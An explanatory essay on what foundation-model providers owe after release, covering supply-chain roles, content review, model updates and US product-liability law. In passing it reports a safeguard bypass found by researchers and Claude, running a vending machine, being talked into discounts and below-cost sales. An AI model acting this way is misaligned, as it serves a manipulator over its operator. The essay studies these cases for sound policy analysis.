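# What foundation-model providers owe after release: monitoring, content review and model updates in downstream applications

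## How a foundation model becomes part of an application

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as a base for other systems. European Union law uses the name "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The best-known foundation models are the large language models behind chatbots, but others exist for images, speech and driving.

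Training a foundation model is expensive, so many firms build their AI products on another company's model. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents, starting from 36 large model companies, and found about 9,700 organisations connected with them, including chipmakers, investors, cloud companies and firms that build applications. When one of those applications harms someone, it is often unclear which company should have prevented it. One view is that the model company's duties end once it releases a reasonably safe model. A more demanding view is that it keeps some duties for as long as others build on the model. What it could fairly owe depends a good deal on what it can see and change after release, which varies considerably.

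### From training to a finished product

One example of an application is a medical adviser, a program that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The provider is the company that trains the language model and sells access to it. The application developer is a software firm that has never trained a large model. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to a library of clinical guidelines, builds the screens and sells the result to hospitals. The deployer is the hospital that offers the program to its patients, and the end user is the patient who types a question. When the patient asks about a dose, the question goes from the patient's phone to the developer's servers, which add the developer's instructions and some passages from the guidelines and send everything to the model. The answer returns by the same route.

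A self-driving car involves the same roles in a different arrangement. The chipmaker NVIDIA is the provider of a family of driving models called Alpamayo. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the family, the models take in video from a car's cameras and produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds, with a written explanation of the manoeuvre. A carmaker that builds a driving system from Alpamayo is the application developer, a taxi company that runs the cars is the deployer, and the passengers are the end users. Pedestrians have no role in the chain but bear much of the risk. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with models derived from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027.

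One company can fill several of these roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A firm that fills every role can trace a fault from the complaint back to the training run. This is much harder when different firms fill the roles because, as Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, each firm can generally see and control only the part it manages.

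### Ways of supplying a model

How much a provider can see depends mostly on whose computers run the model. In the table, "traffic" means the model's inputs and outputs.

| How the model reaches the product | Who can see the traffic | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | The provider, unless the customer has negotiated limits; the application developer | The provider | The provider |
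| Hosted by a cloud company | The cloud company and the application developer; usually not the provider | The provider, by delivering a new version to the cloud company | The cloud company, on its own decision or at the provider's request |
| Run on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer, within its licence; the provider can offer a new version | The customer |
| Built into a device | The device maker, as far as the device reports back | The device maker | The device maker, if the device accepts remote commands; otherwise its owner |
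| Released with open weights | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs a copy |

Even in the first row, the provider's view is limited. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include the prompts and responses of any application that calls its models. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a middle course that OpenAI is testing, in which the company would receive a narrow safety signal about patterns of misuse without keeping the customer's data. A full log would still leave out a lot, such as whether a patient took the dose that the medical adviser discussed.

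When a cloud company hosts a model, the model's provider usually cannot see how customers use it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in its documentation page *Data protection* that it copies each provider's model into accounts the provider cannot enter, so the provider has no access to prompts, answers or logs. Microsoft gives its customers a similar assurance about the OpenAI models it hosts, and its own employees do any human review of flagged traffic. Meta and Mistral still set the licence terms and prices for their models that Microsoft hosts.

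A dispute in 2026 tested this separation. Anthropic decided that traffic to its most capable models must be kept for 30 days on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks can't be detected from a single request, because an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, customers of Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models, had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German practitioner who called this a "deal breaker", and customers with health data asked whether their privacy agreements with AWS would still cover them.

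AWS has since replaced the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, traffic to Fable 5 stays inside AWS, and AWS carries out the human review that Anthropic requires for access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits that review to traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. A provider can therefore require review without reading the conversations itself. The drawback is that the people who read the flagged conversations work for a different company from the people who could retrain the model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic is also introducing an option that lets customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

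Providers can cut off access to a model more effectively than they can see how applications use it. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and asked AWS to cut off access on Bedrock. An application that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped working that day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 before the general return. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new safety classifier. In under three weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn a model worldwide, changed how it behaved and restored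 it, without any work by application developers.

None of this is possible once a copy of the weights, the model's trained parameters, is on someone else's machine. Some providers sell copies privately to known customers. The German company Aleph Alpha, for example, supplied weights for customers to run on their own premises. With an open-weight release, the provider may not know who its customers are. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, warns in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that after such a release providers will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build.

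### Ways of adapting a model

Application developers rarely use a model unchanged. The simplest way to adapt one is prompting, in which the developer writes instructions that are sent to the model with every request, such as "do not recommend prescription drugs". Another method is retrieval. In Microsoft's version, the service searches a data source that the customer has connected and adds relevant passages to the user's prompt. The medical adviser works this way when it answers from the hospital's guidelines. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so if the provider updates the model, the application gets both the fixes and any new faults.

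Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on the developer's own examples, typically pairs of a prompt and a good answer. This produces a separate version of the model. On Microsoft's service, that version belongs to that customer alone and runs on Microsoft's computers. A developer with open weights can fine-tune and run the model on its own computers, without outside monitoring. Later improvements to the original model do not reach the fine-tuned version unless someone repeats the training.

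Distillation is the most extensive form of adaptation. The developer uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo, depends on this step. In NVIDIA's tests, the largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory, but the onboard computer that NVIDIA sells for such cars has 64. The teacher therefore stays in the data centre, and the carmaker distils from it a compact model that can run in the vehicle in real time. NVIDIA advertises that carmakers keep control of their own data throughout and may modify and resell what they make. The model that drives the car is then one that NVIDIA did not train and may never have tested. A large enough change can also shift legal responsibility to the firm that made the change.

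### Safety at release

Before release, a provider can test the model for dangerous abilities and biased or harmful answers, hire people to attack it deliberately (red teaming), train it to refuse certain requests, and write documentation for the firms that will build on it. Partnership on AI recommends all of these steps and asks providers to test foreseeable unintended uses as well as intended ones. It also tells application developers to evaluate their own specific uses, even if the provider has already tested the model. In *Alpamayo2 Super*, the document that accompanies the driving model, NVIDIA rightly calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility", but the phrase doesn't specify how that responsibility is divided.

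A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects the policies of 30 developers and counts 127 distinct prohibitions. Of the 30 policies, 26 prohibited disinformation but only eight restricted medical advice, so a firm building a medical adviser in 2024 would have faced quite different rules depending on its supplier. The policies bind customers because developers write them into their terms of service or the model's licence, and a developer can respond to a breach by limiting queries or closing the account. A model card, the fact sheet that developers publish alongside a model, may also list a use as out of scope, but ignoring it does not breach a contract.

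Enforcement is the weak point of usage policies. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. A provider can close a user's account, but users of open weights may have no account, so the provider has to rely on the licence. A sample licence in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lets the provider end the licence immediately after a serious breach, and the user must then stop using and distributing the model. This gives the provider a legal claim but no way to discover the breach. Alpamayo's licence does not appear to go that far, because the termination clause that NVIDIA describes concerns patent and copyright lawsuits, not unsafe driving.

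The contracts also shift responsibility from providers to users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, found that every service made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability itself. The terms contained many prohibitions but did not describe what the services were suitable for. A firm that builds a medical adviser under such terms is liable for whatever the model writes, with no commitment from the provider that the model is fit for medicine.

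Better testing can only partly close the gap. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that it is easier to reason about a specific system with specific users than about a model that others may adapt for any number of unforeseen systems. A provider can test whether its model gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, but it cannot test the model with a guideline library that a hospital will connect next year, or with instructions that no developer has written yet.

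Faults can also arise from how parts are combined. Neumann and Singh give an invented example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's classifier labels the case a crisis, and an open-weight language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report to the employer. The language model did roughly what the rest of the system prompted it to do, and testing that model alone would not have exposed the problem.

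Some people look for weaknesses on purpose. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. Within three days of the release, the government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic says the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it concedes that making any model fully robust against such techniques is probably impossible. Anthropic could build its new classifier only because someone found the bypass after release. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests.

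Two proposed duties arise from this gap. A duty of content review would require the provider to check what users put into applications built on its model and what the model puts out, and to block, flag or investigate dangerous exchanges. A duty to update would require the provider to change the model when real use reveals faults. If a medical adviser calls a hosted model, the provider usually has the technical means to do both. If a car runs a model distilled from Alpamayo, the carmaker controls both the footage and the onboard model, and NVIDIA could do little without the carmaker's help.

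## The argument for duties after release

The technical means to review traffic or update a model do not by themselves give a provider a duty to do either. The case for such duties rests on five premises:

1. The provider often keeps control of the model after release.
2. Some serious faults appear only when people use the model.
3. The provider can learn of faults that no single application developer would recognise.
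4. The provider can correct a shared fault more cheaply than each of its customers can.
5. Whoever can foresee serious harm to others, and can cheaply prevent it, ought to do so.

The first four premises are factual, so they may be true for one way of supplying a model and false for another. The fifth is a moral principle. No single author appears to have made the whole argument, but legal scholars, policy groups and AI researchers have defended parts of it, sometimes to support a different conclusion.

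### Support for the premises

Much of the support for the claims about control and correction comes from China. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how foundation-model companies govern safety risks, Zhou Hui (2024) argues that these companies understand their technology before regulators do and respond to threats faster. They can improve a model's data and algorithms as soon as a problem appears. Zhou adds that they work upstream, and that every application inherits the defects of the model it is built on. However, Zhou compares providers with government, and a provider may well be quicker than a regulator but still worse placed to respond than the hospital or software firm that uses its model.

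An experiment described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the claim that some faults appear only in use. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic then repeated the trial with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but the system failed with a new group of people after doing well in Anthropic's offices.

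Some faults are also hard to recognise from inside one application. Suppose a hosted model sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms when it works out a dose by body weight. A hospital's medical adviser, a pharmacy's chatbot and a veterinary program, all built on it, each give a few wrong answers. Each developer suspects its own instructions or library, because it wrote those and can inspect them. Someone who saw all the complaints together would suspect the model. Partnership on AI says more generally that providers are "well-positioned to collect, aggregate, and analyze information" about the effects of their systems.

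A provider may be well placed to learn of shared faults and still not hear about them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge fails to pass along the supply chain. The company that trained the model has information about its limitations and known failure modes, but does not know how others will use it. The firms that use it know their own purposes, but may never hear of the failure modes. Commercial confidentiality probably prevents much of this information from being shared. The third premise therefore claims only that the provider *can* learn of shared faults, and it is false of a provider to whom nobody reports anything.

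The provider's fix is cheaper overall than customers' separate workarounds when *F* + *nt* < *nw*, where *F* is the provider's cost of fixing the fault, *n* is the number of affected customers, *t* is each customer's cost of retesting its application after the fix, and *w* is each customer's cost of working around the fault. If the fix costs $200,000, a workaround $5,000 and a retest $1,000, the provider's fix is cheaper when more than 50 customers are affected. If retesting costs more than a workaround, the provider's fix is never cheaper. Some faults also have no good workaround, because a customer of a hosted model can add instructions and filters but cannot retrain the model.

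The moral premise resembles negligence law, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a qualified defence of using negligence to govern how foundation models are developed and released. This section applies the same reasoning to the period after release.

### What each duty needs

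The duty of content review requires that the provider handle the traffic and be able to stop or flag an exchange, and that some serious danger remain after testing. Together with the moral premise, these conditions are nearly enough to establish the duty. A single dangerous exchange can justify review, and the model may be working as its makers intended when a user misuses it, so the duty does not depend on a shared fault. Seeing traffic from many customers helps in some cases, such as when an attacker spreads an attempt over several applications so that each developer sees only a harmless-looking piece.

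The claim about cheap correction gives little support to a duty to review content, because each developer can filter its own traffic and may do it better than the provider. OpenAI offers developers a tool for classifying harmful inputs and outputs, as Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) note in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of laws on false information. Review also reduces privacy, and engineering can't entirely prevent this, because a machine or a person has to examine what patients and other users believed was private. The word "cheaply" in the moral premise has to cover that loss of privacy too.

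The duty to update depends on all five premises, especially those about shared faults and the cost of correction. The provider does not have to read anyone's conversations to fulfil it, since a letter from the hospital with three worked examples of the wrong dose could be enough. The duty can therefore still apply where a cloud company prevents the provider from seeing any traffic, as long as the provider can deliver a new version. The argument for it is weakest on the retesting cost *t*, because a change that fixes one application may break another.

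In the dosing example, content review might stop a dangerous answer before the patient sees it. A model update would correct the underlying error for later patients, including those whose wrong doses would look too ordinary for any filter to flag.

### Proposals that come close

The idea of updating models in response to reports is older than the current chatbots. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) advises researchers to collect reports of problems from the people affected and to consider releasing an improved model. The guidelines in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) recommend that models activate their safeguards when an input looks harmful, and that continuous testing and updates keep the models robust. These recommendations for good practice are not legally binding.

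Policy groups have concentrated on content review. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, calls for content safety tools and a way for end users to report problems when other firms deploy a developer's model. Abbas and colleagues list similar responsibilities for foundation-model providers (moderation, filters, user reporting and redress for harm) but do not include updating the model.

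Chinese legal writing comes closer to binding duties, though much of it concerns infringement rather than physical injury. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) explained in a note on ChatGPT that China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated content, call for service providers to take technical or manual measures. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, argues that generative AI service providers owe a duty of review because they both produce content and manage a platform. Xiong Qi's article on copyright, *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, supports something like updating. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, Xiong would allow the legally required "necessary measures" to include changing the model's parameters.

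Huang and Yang (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, come closest to placing both duties on one company. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The provider would handle complaints, filter material at a copyright owner's request and counter users' attempts to provoke infringing output. It would also remove duplicate works from its data and reduce overfitting, a model's tendency to reproduce its training examples. The filtering amounts to content review, and reducing overfitting amounts to updating the model. But these are only conditions for protection in copyright cases, and a provider could choose not to meet them and risk being found liable. The "service provider" in these Chinese proposals may also be a firm that runs a chatbot on someone else's model.

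### Control, layer by layer

One objection is that providers' control over downstream models varies too much to support a general duty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that firms that modify a model can increase its capabilities or damage its safety features, which can make rules for the original provider ineffective. If a rule required NVIDIA to update every model derived from Alpamayo that runs in a car, NVIDIA would have to change models it does not hold.

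The usual reply is that each party should be responsible for the layer it controls. Cloud companies and their customers already agree to divide duties this way, and ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* proposes the same approach for AI. Under this approach, the provider of a hosted model is responsible for the model's parameters and any filters it runs. The application developer is responsible for its instructions, its guideline library and any fine-tuning it chose to do, and the hospital is responsible for which patients use the program and who supervises them. If only the cloud company can see the traffic, it is responsible for any review. Partnership on AI moved in this direction in 2024, when it extended its guidance from model providers to the firms that adapt models, host them and build applications on them.

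The principle works less well when a fault arises between layers. In the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh imagine, each firm could say with some justification that its own layer worked. Another difficulty arises when knowledge and control are split between parties. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where one party has both. In the dosing example, the hospital knows about the fault, but the provider has control. For the provider to have both, the hospital or its developer would have to report the fault, and the provider would have to maintain a channel for such reports and read them.

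Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", rather than by control alone. The regulated firm that uses the AI, such as a bank, would stay primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would, if anything, give companies like Microsoft more responsibility.

If providers' duties depend on their control over a model, they also have a reason to give up that control. A company could publish a model's weights and announce that it can no longer update anything. The best answer is probably that the company controlled the decision to publish. It cannot have a duty to update copies it doesn't control, but if it knows it will be unable to correct the model later, it has more reason to test the model before publishing it.

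### Foresight and context

The supplier of a general-purpose product cannot foresee every use of it, and Zhou accepts that this is true of foundation models. This is a direct objection to the moral premise, which applies only to foreseeable harm.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard legal answer that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it comes about. An AI agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and no excuse. This argument is about organisations that deploy agents, and it is weaker for providers further up the supply chain. A hospital knows that errors in its AI medical adviser may injure patients, whereas the provider of a general model may know only that someone will use it for medicine.

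A better argument for a duty to update is that duties after release require less foresight than duties at release. Once three developers have reported that the model confuses pounds with kilograms, the provider does not need to predict the fault. The objection still applies to faults that nobody has reported, and the disagreement there is about how hard a provider should look for them.

Others object that the people closest to a use understand it best. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on the duties of generative AI users, Liu and Ma (2025) argue that users should check outputs because users choose the instructions, the settings and the situation. They add that professional users whose work carries high risk should also control the quality of input data and update and maintain the system.

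This objection seriously weakens the case for content review. A question about the lethal dose of paracetamol is routine from a hospital poisons unit and alarming from a teenager on a companion app, and a provider that sees only the words has to guess who is asking. The developer could tell the provider what the application is for, or the provider could review only for material that is dangerous in nearly any setting. Either arrangement leaves most of the judgement to the developer, which seems right.

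The same objection is much weaker against requiring providers to update their models. A hospital pharmacist may be the first to see that a dose is wrong, but cannot retrain a hosted model. Liu and Ma's duty to update makes sense for a hospital that runs its own copy or has put off installing a correction, but it cannot replace the provider's duty when only the provider can produce the correction.

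### Careless customers and unwilling rescuers

Duties on the provider might make its customers careless. A developer that expects the provider to catch dangerous answers may test its medical-advice application less thoroughly. Reed and colleagues address this by adding responsibilities for the provider without removing any from the developer. The developer would still be liable for poor testing, so it would have a reason to test.

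Providers can also be careless, because their terms of service leave them with little to lose. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) compared the terms of five providers, four of which capped their liability at the price paid or at $200 or less. Developers might take less care if providers took on more responsibility, but how much less is an empirical question, and a sensible rule would not depend on a confident guess about it.

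The deepest objection is that the power to prevent harm does not, on its own, create a moral duty to do so. Common-law systems generally do not require a passer-by to pull a stranger out of a pond, even if the rescue would be easy. By the same reasoning, a software company would not have to protect another company's patients just because it could.

Unlike a passer-by, a provider made the model and charges for access to it, and in the dosing example it also caused the fault. This supports the narrower and more plausible principle that a party that helped to create a risk of serious harm ought to prevent that harm if it can foresee it and easily prevent it. That principle still supports a duty to update a hosted model.

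The argument supports content review less strongly when a user abuses a sound model, because most of the wrongdoing is then the user's. A provider that hosts the model still contributes to the harm, because it runs the model that produces each harmful answer and profits from doing so. But its contribution shrinks as the harm gets further from the answer. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, proposes a similar limit on damages, which would exclude harm that occurs downstream of the infringing output.

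Relying on providers' self-interest to correct faults would work only in part, as Zhou explains. Companies act firmly against illegal content and leaks of personal data, which threaten their income and reputation. They have less reason to look for subtle bias, which is expensive to find and rarely causes a scandal. A medical advice application that slightly underestimates pain in one group of patients could go uncorrected for years. Zhou proposes combining legal obligations and public oversight with tax relief for spending on safety, while leaving much of the governing to providers.

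### A steel mill, a map publisher and a navigation service

Three ordinary suppliers show how much depends on the form in which a product reaches its customers.

| | Steel mill | Publisher of printed maps | Navigation service run from its owner's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control after supply | None over delivered steel | None over sold copies; full control of the next edition | Full control of the routes it calculates |
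| Faults that appear in use | A weak batch that cracks under load | A marked footpath that floods every winter | A route that sends lorries under a low bridge |
| Knowledge of shared faults | Only if customers report failures | Only if readers write in | Reports from drivers, and records of where they turn back |
| Correction at the source | Too late for delivered steel | A correction slip or new edition, which many owners will never see | One change, which reaches every later request |

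The steel mill meets more of the premises than one might expect. If several manufacturers complain of cracks, the mill may be the only company able to trace them to one batch. It can warn its customers and stop selling the steel, but it cannot repair a beam that is already in a bridge. The map publisher likewise cannot correct old copies, though its readers know that a printed map goes out of date. The navigation service meets all five premises. It can hardly defend a route as reasonable at the service's launch if it now knows about the low bridge and keeps sending lorries there.

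A foundation model that its provider hosts most resembles the navigation service. If a cloud company hosts the model and withholds the usage data, the provider is like a navigation company that can correct its routes but relies on a partner to tell it where drivers get stuck. A model with open weights is closer to a printed map, except that readers can redraw it and print their own copies. A driving model that a carmaker has distilled and installed is closer to steel, because the carmaker has reshaped the material and only the carmaker can recall the result. The provider can still warn the carmaker about a fault in the teacher model.

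Unlike the operator of a navigation service, the provider of a hosted foundation model often cannot tell how its product will be used. The navigation operator knows that its customers are travelling and can predict most of the ways a bad route might hurt them. The model provider has similar control over its product after release, but it shares much of the ignorance of a steel mill, which may not know whether its steel will become a bridge or a spoon. This is why reports from the field are so important to the case for updating.

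The navigation service also shows that the duty to correct errors is separate from any duty to monitor users for misuse. Its owner could examine every destination for signs that a driver was planning a burglary, but most drivers would object, and the owner usually could not tell a burglar from a visitor. These problems would not excuse the owner from correcting the route under the low bridge.

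## What product law asks of component makers after sale

The provider of a foundation model usually supplies a part of someone else's product, unlike the owner of a navigation service, which deals with drivers under its own name. Courts dealt with parts suppliers long before AI, in cases about furnaces, motors and factory presses. Those cases tend to mix two issues: when the maker of a part must pay for harm that the finished product causes, and what any maker, of a part or a whole machine, must do when it learns of a danger after a sale. A company can win on one issue and lose on the other. For example, a motor maker may have no duty to warn homeowners about fires after the sale but still have to pay for the harm a fire causes.

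In the United States, state judges have developed most of this law. Lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the rules as it understood them. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, and courts sometimes adopt one section and reject another.

### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

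Under section 5 of the Restatement, a company that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The company takes a substantial part in building the component into the product's design, the combination makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The accident behind *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) illustrates the purpose of section 5. A microwave-oven factory in Memphis used a line of Komatsu presses to stamp sheets of metal. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Another firm's layout, drawn up to the factory owner's specifications, placed a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis was reaching in for a scrap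 of metal when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because it found that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left the company. A federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what state law was on the point, and the Tennessee court adopted section 5.

The official comments on section 5 justify the rule on the ground that, if the maker of a sound part were liable for every machine that contained it, the maker would have to learn each customer's business well enough to scrutinize the customer's designs. A similar objection is that a model provider cannot foresee how a hospital will use its model. According to the Tennessee Supreme Court, every court that had considered the rule by 2001 had accepted it. The rule also covers warnings. An article from The Florida Bar explains that the seller of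 a sound component generally has no duty to warn about the finished product unless the seller substantially participated in integrating the component.

A model that confuses pounds with kilograms is defective in itself on any ordinary understanding, so section 5 would give its provider little protection. Most faults in language models are harder to classify. An engineer can check a press against its specification, but nobody has settled how often a general-purpose model may get a dosing question wrong before it counts as defective. A provider whose documentation warns against medical use will argue that the model was sound and that the developer chose an unsuitable component.

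Under the comments, a component maker participates substantially if it designs a component to work specifically in the buyer's product, helps to change the product so that the component fits, or plays a large part in choosing the component. Building to the buyer's specification or giving technical advice about the component is not enough. Answering developers' support questions would therefore not count, but a provider would probably be participating substantially if its engineers picked the model for a hospital's medical adviser, fine-tuned it on the hospital's records and helped to design the screens.

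A provider that studies each customer's application and adjusts the model to suit it is more likely to be liable for the whole application than one that stays uninvolved. This is a problem for anyone who wants providers to do more after release.

### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court, Middle District of Florida, 2025), a plaintiff tried to apply these rules to a company further up an AI supply chain. In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app, spent more and more time alone, and came to feel he was in love with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character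 Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

Google had not sold the app, so Garcia's case against it depended on Google's history with the app's maker, Character Technologies. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which Google later supplied with cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders.

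In May 2025 the court had to decide only whether the claims could go ahead, so it took Garcia's allegations as true. It would have rejected the component claim if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But she also alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google and that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design. On integration, she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. In an earlier case, a supplier's collaboration with the carmaker Saturn on the design of car seats had not counted as substantial participation, but the court thought Google's alleged role went well beyond that. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led Sewell to read too much into its words.

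The reasoning about chips and cloud services is the least convincing part of the decision. Nearly every AI company rents computers, so a rule that treated the supplier as a co-designer of the product would apply very widely. The court did offer a possible limit when it considered a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. According to the allegations, Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. A provider that sells the same hosted model to any customer could point to that difference.

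Two other parts of the ruling bear on what a company owes once its model is in use. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. The court let the product claims about the app's design proceed, but not those about its ideas or expressions. The design faults Garcia listed included the lack of age checks, of a way to report problems and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. These come close to a complaint about missing content review, although the court did not decide that the law requires any of these features. On negligence, it held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. This was enough for a duty of care at that stage of the case, and it resembles the moral premise about foresight and prevention.

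No jury weighed the evidence in *Garcia*. Google denied that it had made the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported that a court filing on January 7, 2026 showed the companies had agreed to settle, on terms not immediately available. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* therefore shows what a plaintiff may argue, but a trial court's rulings do not bind other courts.

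Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. When the firm that sold an application cannot pay, an injured person may be able to recover only from the companies that supplied its parts.

### Warnings and recalls in the United States

Section 10 of the Restatement deals with warnings after a sale. A seller is liable for failing to give one if a reasonable person in its position would have done so, which requires all four of these conditions:

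1. The product creates a substantial risk of harm, and the seller knows this or reasonably should know it.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty can arise even if the product was not defective when it was sold, but the conditions about identifying and reaching people often protect component makers. *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.*, a 2018 Minnesota Supreme Court case, involved motors that McMillan Electric made for Nutech, a Canadian company that built them into ventilators. About 18,000 of the ventilators reached American buyers under the Honeywell name. Nutech told McMillan about fires in the ventilators sometime after 2003, and about ten had broken out by the time one damaged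 a Minnesota house in 2012.

The court found that McMillan knew of a serious risk but had no duty to warn homeowners. McMillan's only customer was Nutech, so it had no records of who owned the ventilators and no effective way to reach them. Nutech also already knew about the fires and had carried out a recall in Canada. The homeowners' insurer could still pursue its other claims against McMillan, including product liability and negligence.

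The provider of a hosted model is much better placed to give warnings than McMillan was. It knows which developers hold accounts and how to contact them, though it does not know the patients who use a medical adviser. It can assume developers have not heard of a fault it has just discovered, and they can act on a warning by switching to another version or turning off the feature. This makes a strong case for warning developers but a weak one for warning patients directly. A company that has released open weights to strangers is closer to McMillan's position, though it can at least post a notice where people download the model.

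Minnesota previously used a looser set of factors, one of which was whether the company had already warned people voluntarily. The Minnesota Supreme Court preferred section 10 partly because that factor discouraged companies from giving voluntary warnings. AI providers should welcome the change, since they publish a good deal about their own models' failings.

What a seller "should know" depends on how it handles the reports it receives. *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the federal district court in New Hampshire, involved a man who was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron. The family wanted a warning on the back of the cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information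 on within the company. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognise the duty in section 10, and it let the injured man's side present its evidence at trial. A hospital pharmacist's letter to a model provider's support desk could likewise be evidence of what the provider should have known.

Most American states now recognise some duty to warn after a sale, but Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and medical device makers, reports that Illinois does not.

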